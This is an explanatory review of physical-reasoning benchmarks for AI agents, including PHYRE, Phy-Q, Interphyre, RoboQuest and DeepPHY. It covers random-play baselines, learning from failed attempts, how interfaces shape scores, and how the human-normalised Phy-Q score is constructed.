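An agent that guesses blindly, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, solves nearly two thirds of the tasks within 100 attempts. It would look competent if a benchmark reported only the share of tasks eventually solved, but its AUCCESS score is 17. If the chance is 10%, however, even an AUCCESS score of 60 could come from luck. Any result that allows several attempts therefore needs to be compared with that of a random agent given the same number of attempts.

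Real tasks vary in difficulty. In PHYRE's two-ball tier, about 0.3% of random actions succeed, but the random agent's AUCCESS is about 3, half the value in the table. Bakhtin and colleagues found that random play solves a few tasks within a few attempts, while others take thousands. This lowers the score because many of the random successes come from the easy tasks, and further attempts at a solved task do not raise the score.

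### Trial and error as a sign of understanding

The formula describes an agent that learns nothing from its failures. A person who sees a ball land short usually moves it in the right direction next time, and choosing that direction takes some knowledge of physics. On this view, a benchmark should also measure what agents do after a failure.

Bakhtin and colleagues expect that a reader who fails one of their PHYRE puzzles will see what happened and correct the attempt. They want agents to do the same with the images PHYRE provides. They call this skill *counterfactual reasoning*, which means working out what would have happened if the attempt had been slightly different.

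The agents that Bakhtin and colleagues tested on PHYRE do not use a failed attempt to choose the next one. The deep Q-network tries placements in a fixed order, even after a failure. Since neighbouring placements get similar ratings, it may try several nearly identical ones that all fail for the same reason. When Bakhtin and colleagues gave it more candidates to rate, its score rose at first, then levelled off and sometimes fell, which they attributed to this lack of variety. Even the version that keeps learning during the test updates only between tasks. PHYRE allows informed trial and error, but these results measure how well an agent ranks its guesses.

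*Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2020) studies how people learn from failed attempts. It introduces the Virtual Tools game, which appeared at about the same time as PHYRE and resembles it. The player places one of three simply shaped tools in a two-dimensional scene. The physics then runs, and the player succeeds if a particular object ends up in a goal area. After a failure, the scene resets. People solved a wide range of these puzzles in a handful of attempts.

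The proposed explanation for this is a model called "sample, simulate, update". It first samples possible actions, favouring ones that bring the tool into contact with a movable object. It then simulates each action in an imprecise internal physics engine, which represents a person's mental picture of what would happen, and acts when a simulated result is good enough. Finally, it uses both the simulated and the real outcomes to update its estimate of which actions are promising. The model matched people's performance across 30 levels of the game.

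If the model is right, mental simulation lets people succeed within a few attempts, but it is too rough for them to succeed reliably on the first. Trial and error would then work together with understanding, since a person's first attempt already reflects knowledge of physics and each failure corrects an estimate. That is hard to reconcile with Phy-Q's one-shot test of learning agents, which treats every extra attempt as a lack of understanding.

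According to Xue and colleagues' comparison of testbeds, Virtual Tools sorts its puzzles by physical situation and includes data from human players, which PHYRE lacks, but it has no program to generate variations of the puzzles. This makes it less suited to testing whether an agent can solve new versions of a familiar puzzle.

Comparing success rates across attempts can distinguish the two kinds of trial and error. If an agent learns from a failure, its next attempt at the same task should succeed more often than its first. The tasks it fails at first are harder than average, so a rise in the success rate would be good evidence that the agent uses what it saw.

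### Language models that run experiments

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) presents Interphyre, a benchmark that lets a language model investigate a puzzle before solving it. Its 25 levels are modelled on PHYRE's, and each generates many tasks, as a PHYRE template does. The model must place a red ball, choosing its position and radius. For every task, a program searched a grid of placements and confirmed that at least one works, so the model cannot fail because a task is impossible. The model also receives the objects' exact positions and sizes as text, which rules out errors from misreading a picture.

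Chandra and colleagues compared three conditions:

- The model answers outright. It sees the starting scene, reasons briefly and commits to one placement.
- The model interacts. It has up to 25 turns, in which it can inspect the scene, run part of a simulation, read which objects touched, or try a placement. The task ends with the first success, so the model may make many attempts.
- The model interacts with the help of notes. It first plays 56 practice tasks from the same level, and a language model compares the successes with the failures and writes short notes about them. The notes then stay fixed during the test, which uses 50 different tasks from that level.

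The condition with notes tests within-template generalization, in PHYRE's terms. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the two hardest levels. Sonnet 4.6 is a mid-sized model from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra is a newer, stronger one from OpenAI.

| Model and level | Outright | Interaction | Interaction with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, catapult | 0 | 11 | 83 |
| Sonnet 4.6, pass the parcel | 0 | 20 | 96 |
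| GPT-6 Astra, catapult | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, pass the parcel | 6 | 56 | 76 |

In the catapult level, the red ball has to fall on one side of a catapult's arm so that the arm throws a green ball to a blue one. GPT-6 Astra solved none of these tasks without interaction, even with more time to reason, and on 13 of the 50 it used up its text allowance before answering. It solved 92% when it could interact, because it did not know what this particular catapult would do until it had run a few experiments.

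The simulation is deterministic and the model is given the location of every object, so in principle it could have calculated the answer. But the result depends too sensitively on the details for this to work in practice. This makes poor precision hard to tell apart from missing information, because an agent whose prediction is slightly off is in the same position as one that has not been told how the catapult behaves.

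### The catapult in task 64

Test task 64 shows how Sonnet 4.6 used its notes. The scene is about ten units wide, and the blue ball was at 3.50 on the horizontal axis. According to the notes, a good first guess is to drop the red ball on the right half of the arm from a low height, −0.5 on the vertical axis. A higher drop usually shortens the throw, and a change of 0.25 in height usually moves the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units.

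Sonnet tried the suggested drop in a trial run, and the green ball landed at 4.78, too far to the right. To shorten the throw, Sonnet raised the drop height by 0.5, to 0.0, and the green ball landed at −0.92, behind the catapult. The change moved the landing point by 5.7 units, far more than the usual 3 to 4.

When a small change has an unexpectedly large effect, the rule in the notes is to stop adjusting in small steps and try the midpoint between the last two placements. Sonnet dropped the ball from −0.25, and the green ball landed at 3.29, 0.21 from the target. Under the notes, anything within 0.8 is close enough to submit, so Sonnet submitted that placement and solved the task on its sixth turn.

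The notes record where to drop the ball and how height affects the throw, which are facts about this catapult. They also record a search method, halving the interval, that would work for many problems unrelated to physics. Both kinds of knowledge helped, but a success rate cannot show how much each contributed.

### The same notes with less feedback

Chandra and colleagues tested whether the notes were enough on their own by giving Sonnet 4.6 the same finished notes and varying what it could learn during the test. Each figure is the percentage of 50 tasks solved in a single run.

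| What the model gets besides the notes | Catapult | Pass the parcel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, one placement at once | 16 | 22 | 19 |
| No feedback, up to 25 turns of reasoning before one placement | 42 | 48 | 45 |
| Up to 25 placements, with only "success" or "failure" after each | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| All the simulation tools | 86 | 96 | 91 |

Without notes, the model solved no tasks with one placement. With notes, it solved 19%, and longer reasoning raised this to 45%, although the model could not test anything. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the notes contain physical understanding that the model can apply to a new scene by thinking about it.

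The 19% is weak evidence for that, because the notes for the catapult level recommend a specific starting position, and that position may solve some tasks by itself. It would then be the kind of master solution PHYRE's designers tried to rule out. The rise to 45% is more convincing, because further reasoning would not help an agent that only copied the recommended position.

Most of the remaining gain came from repeated attempts. With only "success" or "failure" as feedback, the model solved 90% of the tasks on both levels, as many as with all the tools. By the chance formula, if each placement on the catapult level had the same 16% chance of success as the first, 25 independent placements would solve 99% of the tasks. The model reached 90%, so it need not have learned anything from its failures except not to repeat them. In this test, understanding mattered mainly because it made each guess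 much better than a random one.

Chandra and colleagues combined the notes from three easier levels, removed the level-specific details, and gave the result to Sonnet 4.6 on the catapult level, which it had not practised. It solved 44% of the tasks with interaction, up from 11%. This is closer to a test of understanding than success on a practised level, because a starting position from another level would be useless. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, solved 50% of the tasks on another level with the right notes, 12% with none, and 9% with unadapted notes from a different level. The notes therefore do not help merely by making the model's instructions longer.

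Researchers can also use Interphyre to find out why a successful attempt worked. They can pause a simulation, save its exact state, and continue it twice from that point, once unchanged and once with a single change. In one catapult task, the green ball bounced off a black ball on its way to the target, and the attempt failed when Chandra and colleagues removed the black ball. In another, the green ball flew straight to the target, and removing the black ball made no difference. Both successes would get the same score, whatever the agent had intended. Researchers could compare the agent's stated plan with the object that mattered to tell whether it succeeded as planned or by luck.

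### Hiding the mechanism in RoboQuest

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of missing information more directly by hiding the same mechanism from the same agents. The benchmark gives a simulated robot arm ten kitchen tasks, each of which depends on something the arm can't see at first.

In the puzzle box task, a chain of sliding bolts locks a lid, and some bolts block others. In one version, the agent can see which bolt blocks which. In the other, a cover hides this, and the agent has to work out the order by trying the bolts and seeing which ones move. Both versions require the same manual skills, so a lower success rate with the cover mainly reflects difficulty in discovering the mechanism. The table includes boxes with chains of four or five bolts.

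| Model | Solved, mechanism visible | Solved, mechanism hidden | Average decisions, visible | Average decisions, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 96% | 85 | 120 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 60% | 106 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 37% | 94 | 176 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 35% | 107 | 175 |

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 performed equally well when they could see the mechanism, so a test with only the visible version would have ranked them as equals. With the cover on, GPT-6 Astra needed more decisions but solved as many boxes as with the cover off, while Opus 5.5 solved far fewer. About half of Opus 5.5's failures included pulling a blocked bolt three or more times without changing the plan, which is trial and error without learning. Some of its failures may come from the limit of 200 decisions per task, since it used 176 on average with the cover on.

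RoboQuest also classifies failures, using a program with fixed rules. For each goal that an agent misses, the program looks for the earliest error that the agent did not repair. Liu and colleagues sort these errors into four categories. In 39% of GPT-6 Astra's failures, the agent never obtained the evidence it needed. In 25%, it had the evidence but decided wrongly. In 23%, it chose a suitable action but carried it out badly, and in 13%, it succeeded in an action but disturbed something else.

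In a follow-up test of individual actions, such as opening a drawer or turning a cube, the models were given the hidden information. GPT-6 Astra completed 80% of these actions and Opus 5.5 completed 81%, yet GPT-6 Astra solved 1.7 times as many of the full tasks as Opus 5.5. Manual skill therefore does not explain the difference in full-task results.

### More experiments without better answers

In PHYRE and Interphyre, an experiment can also be a winning attempt, so an agent that runs more experiments has more chances to succeed by luck. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) separates experimenting from answering. The agent investigates a scene in a three-dimensional simulator, where it can apply forces, move objects, advance time and take measurements. It then submits one final answer to a question, such as which of several spheres is hollow or how much friction a surface has, and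 running more experiments does not give it more guesses.

Chan and colleagues tested seven language models on 105 scenes. They gave the models 5, 10, 15 or 20 rounds of experiments and told them the limit in advance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Rounds allowed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K-2.5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.5 | 27.4 | 51.4 | 40.5 |
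| 10 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 49.5 | 39.6 |
| 15 | 51.4 | 46.7 | 48.6 | 42.3 |
| 20 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 50.5 | 40.5 |

More rounds helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K-2.5 a great deal but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Chan and colleagues suggest that extra rounds can lead a model to doubt a correct answer, but GPT-5.5's fall from 51.4% to 48.6% is a difference of three scenes, which could easily be chance. All four models are older than the strongest ones in the Interphyre and RoboQuest tests, so the exact rates may be out of date.

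A simpler explanation for at least some of the flat results is that the models answered too early. In one scene, a model had to find the angle at which an object starts to slide down a slope. It could have tilted the slope in steps until the object moved. Instead it read the slope's current angle and submitted that, using only two of its five rounds. More rounds do not help an agent that does not recognize it needs more evidence. RoboQuest's agents made a similar mistake when they left drawers and cupboards unopened.

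Chan and colleagues also argue that the models are weakest at carrying out experiments in which each step depends on the last result, not at combining physical concepts. They cite the scenes that need only one concept but a long, adaptive procedure, where GPT-5.5 answered 37% correctly, Opus 4.7 answered 25%, and four of the other five models scored below 10%. If that were right, scenes that need an equally adaptive procedure and several concepts should be at least as hard, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 answered 67% and 72% of those correctly. Something else must make the single-concept scenes difficult, perhaps the kind of answer they require.

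## What the agent sees and what it can do

A template fixes the physics of a puzzle, but researchers also decide how the agent receives the scene and what form its answer must take. These choices affect which abilities the test measures. For example, an agent that picks its answer from a short list is less likely to fail through poor aim, but it may be more likely to succeed by luck.

### Inputs and actions in Phy-Q, PHYRE and DeepPHY

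*DeepPHY* adapts PHYRE and five other environments for vision-language models. The table compares its version of PHYRE with the original, with Phy-Q, and with the version that Xu and colleagues used to retest several of the models.

| Test | What the agent receives | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Phy-Q | A screenshot of 480 × 640 pixels, or a list of object outlines | A release point and, for some birds, a moment to trigger the power (the learning agents choose only one of 180 angles) |
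| PHYRE | A 256 × 256 grid of colour codes | Any position and radius for the ball |
| DeepPHY's PHYRE | A picture, and a copy with a 5 × 5 grid drawn over it | One of 25 cells and one of 5 ball sizes |
| Xu and colleagues' PHYRE | A picture with an 8 × 8 grid | One of 64 cells and one of 8 ball sizes |

Phy-Q's outlines give the corner points of each object and the colours it contains. Xue and colleagues leave out mass and friction because an agent in the real world could not observe them directly. An agent that receives outlines does not have to find the objects, but it still has to work out from a block's colour that the block is stone and therefore heavy. The learning agents did better with outlines than with screenshots on familiar templates, so misreading the picture probably explains some of their failures.

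PHYRE's colour codes are simpler than a screenshot because they contain no shading or texture. An agent still has to work out which cells of the grid belong to the same object.

*DeepPHY* replaces PHYRE's free placement with a grid because vision-language models are unreliable at writing exact coordinates. The ball goes in the centre of the chosen cell, and each cell is about 51 pixels wide in a 256-pixel-wide scene. In the earlier example, the agent had to drop its ball slightly to the left of the green ball on the platform. On this grid, it can do that only if a cell's centre happens to be in the right place.

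The 25 cells and five sizes give 125 possible actions, so ten attempts cover 8% of them. The 512-action format mentioned in an earlier section is Xu and colleagues' finer grid, where ten attempts cover 2% of the actions.

Unlike the original PHYRE, *DeepPHY* counts an invalid placement as an attempt, so a model can lose attempts by misjudging where the objects are.

### DeepPHY's six environments

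Besides PHYRE, the suite includes I-PHYRE (removing blocks), Kinetix (controlling motors and thrusters), a pool simulator, and the commercial games Angry Birds and Cut the Rope (cutting ropes so that a piece of candy reaches a small monster). *DeepPHY* counts 17 models, but this seems to include the random agent, since the results cover only 16 others. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

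Each model played under two kinds of instructions, either giving only an action or also predicting what the action would do. After a failure, the model saw its earlier actions and pictures of their results. The table shows success rates in per cent for the action-only instructions, with the number of models that beat random play.

| Environment | Form of the answer | Tries allowed | Random play | Best model | Models above random play, of 16 |
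|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | A cell and a ball size | 10 | 7.6 | 23.1 (GPT-o3) | 13 |
| I-PHYRE | Numbered blocks with removal times | 10 | 62.5 | 81.7 (GPT-o3) | 5 |
| Kinetix | On, off or reverse for each part | 16 decisions | 20.0 | 26.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 6 |
| Pool | One of 3 speeds and one of 9 spins | 15 shots | 48.0 | 100.0 (GPT-4o-mini) | 8 |
| Angry Birds | An angle and a power | One per bird | 17.6 | 41.2 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 15 |
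| Cut the Rope | Commands such as "cut rope 3" | 10 | 11.4 | 26.1 (Claude Opus 4) | 12 |

*DeepPHY* reports that most models did not surpass random play. That is true of I-PHYRE and Kinetix, but not of PHYRE or the two commercial games.

The interface removes some difficulties and adds others. In Angry Birds, the model chooses only the launch and is told to assume that each bird's power will be used well. It therefore doesn't need the timing that Phy-Q's manoeuvring scenario requires, but it must aim without a flight-planning module. In Kinetix, each decision lasts for 16 simulation steps, so a model can't make quick corrections.

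To reduce errors of perception, the team numbered the movable parts in several environments. It compared Kinetix with and without these labels and concluded that they help on small levels and distract models on larger ones. But the random agent, which doesn't look at the picture and so can't be affected by labels, scored 31% without them and 40% with them on the 24 medium-sized levels. Differences of that size can therefore arise by chance, so the evidence about labels is weak.

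Labels also leave some perception problems unsolved. *DeepPHY* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3 on a Cut the Rope level with four ropes, two of them crossing. Gemini counted three ropes. GPT-o3 counted four but connected them to the wrong points, and was still wrong after a hint. A model that misreads the ropes may cut the wrong one even if it understands how the candy would swing.

### How far random play gets

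Xu and colleagues remeasured all success rates on PHYRE and I-PHYRE using only tasks held out from their own training. On this smaller set, random play solved 53.3% of I-PHYRE games within ten attempts, compared with 10.8% of PHYRE tasks.

Random play in I-PHYRE solves 23.3% of games on the first attempt and 53.3% within ten. If all games were equally hard, ten independent tries would solve 1 − (1 − 0.233)¹⁰, or 93% of them, so the games differ greatly in difficulty. The results would roughly fit a set in which a random try succeeds 44% of the time on just over half of the games and almost never on the rest. A model that scores 50% may have solved only the easy games, so the harder ones are the real test of whether it can plan.

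Random play also benefits from trying varied actions. In *DeepPHY*, 11 of the 16 models beat it on their first attempt at I-PHYRE, but only five were still ahead after ten. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, solved 36% of the games on its first attempt and 38% after ten, while random play rose from 20.5% to 62.5%. The models' ranking therefore depends on how many attempts they get. *DeepPHY* set the models to give almost the same answer each time, which may have made them worse at searching for solutions.

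Pool shows the opposite pattern. Random play pots the 9-ball on the first shot in 2.3% of trials. Fifteen independent tries at that rate would succeed about 30% of the time, but random play reached 48% after fifteen shots. The table does not reset between shots, so earlier shots can clear balls out of the way or leave the 9-ball nearer a pocket.

In an extreme case, GPT-4o-mini got a perfect score in pool by choosing medium speed and top spin for every shot. Since the starting position apparently did not vary, the same series of shots potted the 9-ball in every trial. *DeepPHY* describes this result as misleading. The best score from a model that varied its shots was 75%.

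### Does a simpler interface make guessing easier?

Restricting actions to a coarse grid made little difference to how often random guessing succeeded on PHYRE. Random play solved 7.6% of tasks within ten attempts on DeepPHY's 125-action grid, compared with 7.7% of one-ball tasks in the original PHYRE, which allowed free placement. The grid removes successful placements along with unsuccessful ones, so the share that works stays about the same.

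The grid may make some tasks impossible. Random first placements succeed 1.12% of the time, which is an average of about 1.4 working actions per task out of 125. Since some tasks have several working actions, many others may have none. When Xu and colleagues collect training examples, they skip any task that no action on the grid can solve. GPT-o3's 23.1% may therefore be closer to the highest possible score than it looks.

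In pool, the interface makes it easier to succeed by guessing. The simulator automatically aims the cue ball at the lowest-numbered ball, so the model doesn't have to choose a direction, which is arguably the main skill in the game. It only picks one of 27 combinations of speed and spin.

Simplifying an interface is less risky when it rounds the agent's choice than when it makes part of the choice for the agent. With rounding, the agent must still know where the ball should go, though researchers have to check that each task remains solvable. When the simulator aims for the agent, a success no longer shows that the agent understood the direction of the collision. Phy-Q's flight-planning module is a milder case of this, because the agent still chooses the target.

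Scores from different interfaces are also hard to compare. For example, GPT-6 Astra's success on Interphyre's catapult tasks does not show how well it would do when working from DeepPHY's pictures.

### Predicting the outcome before acting

In *DeepPHY*, asking models to predict what an action would do before taking it, as people seem to do, raised the final score of only 4 of the 16 models on PHYRE and 3 on I-PHYRE. Claude Opus 4 improved on PHYRE, from 7% to 13%, but fell on I-PHYRE, from 72% to 51%.

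The paper's own figures show that 11 of the 16 models did better in pool with prediction, although it also reports that prediction did not help most models there. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 68% to 43%, while GPT-o3's rose from 26% to 42%. Neither change is strong evidence of whether prediction helps, because pool scores depend so much on one repeated layout.

In a Kinetix task, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly predicted that its first command would move an object towards the target. It then repeated the command, although the object had changed position and was already moving, and the object hit an obstacle. The team concludes that current models are better at describing physics than at using it for control. In this case, the model may also have misjudged the object's speed, which it had to work out by comparing still images.

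Xu and colleagues tested prediction differently, by having one copy of a model propose several actions and a second copy estimate how likely each was to succeed. When they tried this with GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B in all six environments, every score fell. On PHYRE, Gemini's score fell from 22% to 12%. Poor predictions apparently led the models to reject good proposals.

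### Training on two environments and testing on four

Xu and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to predict the results of actions. For each PHYRE and I-PHYRE training task, a program listed every successful action and an equal number of varied failures. The prediction model learned from these actions and from pictures of what happened after each one. A second model, which proposes actions, learned first from stronger models' solutions and then by reinforcement learning over series of attempts.

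In use, the second model draws 32 proposals, and the prediction model scores them. On PHYRE, the score also depends on the predicted success of neighbouring cells and ball sizes. This favours placements that would still work if slightly off, much as PHYRE's stability check does.

The table gives success rates in per cent for the version with 7 billion parameters.

| Environment | Random play | Before training | After training | After training, with the prediction model |
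|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE (trained) | 10.8 | 10.1 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| I-PHYRE (trained) | 53.3 | 32.4 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Kinetix | 21.4 | 13.5 | 19.2 | 19.0 |
| Pool | 48.0 | 26.5 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Angry Birds | 17.6 | 20.6 | 45.6 | 47.1 |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4 | 9.1 | 17.1 | 21.2 |

Most of the improvement came from training the model that acts, and the prediction model usually added a few points. The best evidence that the skill carried over is from Angry Birds, where the system cleared 16 of 34 levels, two more than the best model in DeepPHY. The pool result is weaker evidence because the layout repeats.

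Xu and colleagues attribute the weak Kinetix result to the game's need for fine control of individual parts, whereas the other environments mostly involve the motion of whole objects. The answer format may also matter. In PHYRE and I-PHYRE, a model submits a complete plan and cannot revise it during the run, so it does not learn to adjust an object that is already moving.

The full system solved 13% of the I-PHYRE games on its first attempt, below random play's 23%, but 93% within ten attempts, so its strength there was in correcting itself. On PHYRE it solved 15% on the first attempt, ten times as many as random play, so it had also learned something about where to place the ball.

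In another experiment, the number of attempts determined which model did better. Xu and colleagues trained one model on solutions that worked the first time and another on solutions that came after several failures, both without reinforcement learning. On the first attempt at PHYRE, the model trained on immediate solutions scored 13.2% and the other scored 3.7%. After ten attempts, the model that had seen failures was ahead, with 36.1% against 29.1%.

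### Summaries of what happened

A model that gets pictures of a failed attempt has to work out what went wrong from the pictures. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, instead gave models a written list of events. They also used newer models than DeepPHY did, including two from the Qwen 3.6 series.

The method starts from a simulation trace, the simulator's record of where every object was at each moment. Short programs search the trace for patterns such as a bounce, an object losing its support or a ball hitting a cushion. A bounce detector looks for an object that stops falling and starts rising. A language model writes many versions of each program, and an automatic search keeps the versions that give similar output for similar traces and add information the other detectors miss. Each environment has its own set of 12 patterns, named by a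 person or a language model.

After an attempt, the model playing receives a list of the detected events and a picture of the starting scene. The table shows success rates within ten attempts, in per cent, using patterns named by people.

| Model | Feedback | PHYRE | I-PHYRE | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion parameters | Pictures | 8.1 | 21.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion parameters | List of events | 9.3 | 36.1 | 70.0 |
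| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion parameters | Pictures | 13.2 | 45.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion parameters | List of events | 22.2 | 55.5 | 86.5 |

The lists helped every model that Memery and Subr tested, although the smallest model's gain on PHYRE was within the margin of error. Patterns that a language model had named worked about as well on PHYRE and in pool, but usually a little worse on I-PHYRE.

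The gains suggest that some failures with pictures come from misreading the outcome of an attempt. The size of that share is unclear, because the lists come from the simulator's exact record and can include brief contacts that the pictures miss. Even with the lists, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on I-PHYRE, below the 62.5% that random play reached in DeepPHY, though the two studies' settings may differ. Comparing the model's scores with and without the lists would not have shown that it may do worse than random play.

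Memery and Subr found that adding patterns on PHYRE helped little after about ten, and the success rate stayed near 20%, so most of the remaining difficulty seems to have other causes. Their version of PHYRE has 64 cells and only three ball sizes, so some tasks may have no solution. A list of past events also cannot help with the first attempt, when the model has only the starting scene.

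## Comparing agents with people: the Phy-Q score

An agent's pass rate on Phy-Q is hard to judge without knowing how well people do on the same kind of task. In *Phy-Q*, Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021) therefore tested human players and used the results to build the Phy-Q score, on which the average person gets 100 and an agent choosing random actions gets 0.

### The human study

Twenty volunteers each played two tasks from every scenario except manoeuvring, where they played four, one for each type of bird with a power. The game showed them the path the bird would take, so that they would not need precise aim. They had up to five attempts at each task. For each attempt, Xue and colleagues counted the time from the task loading to the first shot as thinking time.

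On average, the volunteers needed 1.86 attempts per task and spent a total of 23.7 seconds thinking across those attempts. They solved almost every task within five attempts. Xue and colleagues take the low number of attempts as evidence that the tasks require little dexterity once a player has the right idea, and the thinking time as evidence that finding the idea takes some care.

The designers wanted anyone who understood a template's rule to solve it in one attempt, but the volunteers needed nearly two on average. This doesn't clearly show whether dexterity was a problem, since a player who needed a second attempt may have had the wrong idea or had the right one and missed. In NovPhy, Gamage and colleagues found that people generally did worse when a task required a very accurate shot.

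The volunteers had their lowest average pass rates on non-greedy actions and adequate timing, but they left the largest share of tasks unsolved in the relative weight scenario. Xue and colleagues observed that people were overconfident in their wrong actions. This may be why repeated attempts helped less with relative weight, since a player who stays convinced that the heavy block is the right one can use all five attempts on it.

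### From pass rates to a score

A volunteer's pass rate gives partial credit for tasks solved after the first attempt. As Xue and colleagues explain in the project's online repository, a success on the first attempt counts as 1, on the second as 0.8, and so on down to 0.2 on the fifth, while an unsolved task counts as 0. The volunteers averaged 0.83 over the fifteen scenarios. An agent's pass rate is the share of its attempts that succeed.

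The Phy-Q score is modelled on *deviation IQ*, which expresses a person's test result as a distance from the population average. The unit of distance is the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely people's results spread around their average. For each scenario, let *a* be the agent's pass rate on the unseen templates, *h* the average human pass rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the human pass rates. The agent's distance from the average person is:

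*z* = (*a* − *h*) / *σ*

A negative *z* means that the agent did worse than the average person. Averaging *z* over thirteen scenarios gives *Z*. If *Z*ᵣ is the same average for the random agent, then:

Phy-Q score = 100 + *Z* × 100 / |*Z*ᵣ|

The average person has a *Z* of 0 and so scores 100. The random agent's second term is −100, so it scores 0.

Xue and colleagues give the scaling factor, 100 / |*Z*ᵣ|, as 13.58. Random play is therefore 100 / 13.58, or about 7.4, standard deviations below the average person. Bambirds, the best agent, scores 14, which is 86 points below the human average of 100, or about 6.3 standard deviations (86 / 13.58). The same calculation gives the other distances in the table.

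| Player | Phy-Q score | Standard deviations below the average person |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 100 | 0 |
| Bambirds | 14 | 6.3 |
| Eagle's Wing | 12 | 6.5 |
| Datalab | 7 | 6.8 |
| Random agent | 0 | 7.4 |
| Pig Shooter | −2 | 7.5 |

Ordinary IQ uses 15 points per standard deviation. On that scale, Bambirds would score about 5 and the random agent about −10.

The formula can be rearranged into a simpler one. If *r* is the random agent's pass rate in a scenario, the human average cancels out of the difference between *Z* and *Z*ᵣ, which leaves:

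Phy-Q score = 100 × [sum of (*a* − *r*) / *σ*] / [sum of (*h* − *r*) / *σ*]

The score is therefore the agent's progress from random play to the average person's performance, as a percentage, with more weight on scenarios where *σ* is small. Bambirds scores 14%. Because the standard deviations serve only as weights, doubling all of them would not change any agent's score.

Xue and colleagues describe a score above 100 as superhuman, but because people already average 0.83, an agent that passed every task would score only about 120 if all scenarios had equal weight.

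### Why the score omits two scenarios

The Phy-Q score leaves out the single force and multiple forces scenarios because both are solved by hitting the pig, and the trajectory planner supplies the release point. Pig Shooter, which only fires at pigs, did very well in those two scenarios without any physical reasoning. Over all fifteen scenarios, it had a higher pass rate than three of the four learning agents.

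A direct shot rarely works in the other thirteen scenarios. The random agent sometimes hits a useful block there by accident, but Pig Shooter never aims at one. The scale extends below zero, which is how Pig Shooter gets −2.

### How Bambirds overtakes Eagle's Wing

Over the thirteen scenarios, Eagle's Wing passed 11.4% of its tries and Bambirds 10.2%, yet Bambirds has the higher Phy-Q score. Xue and colleagues explain that the score positions agents relative to human performance. Both agents are compared with the same human averages, though, so only the scenario weights can reverse their order. Bambirds must have done better than Eagle's Wing in scenarios where the volunteers' pass rates varied little, because those carry more weight.

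In an invented example, people's pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.05 in scenario A and 0.20 in scenario B. Two agents perform identically in the other eleven scenarios.

| Agent | Pass rate in A | Pass rate in B | Average pass rate | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 10% | 15% | 4.7 points |
| Second agent | 10% | 30% | 20% | 3.7 points |

A gain of one standard deviation in one scenario adds 13.58 / 13 points, or just over one. The first agent gains 4 standard deviations (0.20 / 0.05) and half of one (0.10 / 0.20), which together add 4.7 points. It scores higher than the second agent although it passes fewer tasks.

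The weights also affect the size of the scores. With equal weights and the fifteen-scenario averages for random play (4.3%) and people (0.83), Bambirds would score about 8 and Eagle's Wing about 9. Nearly half of Bambirds' score of 14 may therefore come from the weighting. Even if random play had never succeeded, equal weights would give Bambirds only about 12.

One argument for these weights is that when nearly everyone does equally well in a scenario, an agent's failure there suggests that it lacks something basic. But the standard deviation can also be small for reasons unrelated to physics, including the design of the study.

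### Standard deviations from two tasks per person

In most scenarios, a volunteer's pass rate is the average of two results, so it can change only in steps of 0.1, each equal to one extra attempt at one task. Dividing the overall gap between people and random play, about 0.79, by 7.4 suggests that a typical standard deviation is also about 0.1. Small chance differences in the number of attempts can therefore change the weights considerably.

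If 19 volunteers solved both tasks in a scenario on the first attempt and one needed a second attempt at one of them, the standard deviation would be about 0.02. An agent that raised its pass rate there by ten percentage points would raise its score by nearly five points, compared with half a point where the standard deviation is 0.20. If all 20 volunteers had solved both tasks on the first attempt, the standard deviation would be zero and the formula would not work.

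Manoeuvring probably gets extra weight because the volunteers played four tasks in that scenario instead of two. Averages of four results tend to vary less than averages of two, which lowers the standard deviation. The learning agents cannot choose when to trigger a bird's power, so the extra weight goes to a scenario that requires an action they don't have.

### Five attempts against one

The volunteers could try again after a failure, while a learning agent had one try at each test task. Xue and colleagues used the partial-credit rule to make the comparison fair, but the scores of people and agents are still not on the same scale.

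Suppose a player has a 53% chance of success on each attempt, regardless of earlier results. With up to five attempts per task and partial credit, this player would average about 0.83, the same as the volunteers. An agent whose single attempts succeed equally often would have a pass rate of 0.53. With equal weights, its Phy-Q score would be about 62, although it plays just as well.

The mismatch does not explain most of the gap between people and the agents tested so far. If Bambirds' tries were independent and earned partial credit in the same way, its pass rate of 10% would rise to at most 27%, still far below people's 83%. The mismatch would matter more for an agent that came close to human performance.

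People's success rate on the first attempt would be a better basis for comparison with the learning agents, but it can't be calculated from the published averages. It could be anywhere from 14%, if the volunteers solved all the remaining tasks on the second attempt, to about 80%, if they needed all five attempts on those tasks. Researchers could calculate the true figure from the repository, which lists how many attempts each volunteer needed for each task.

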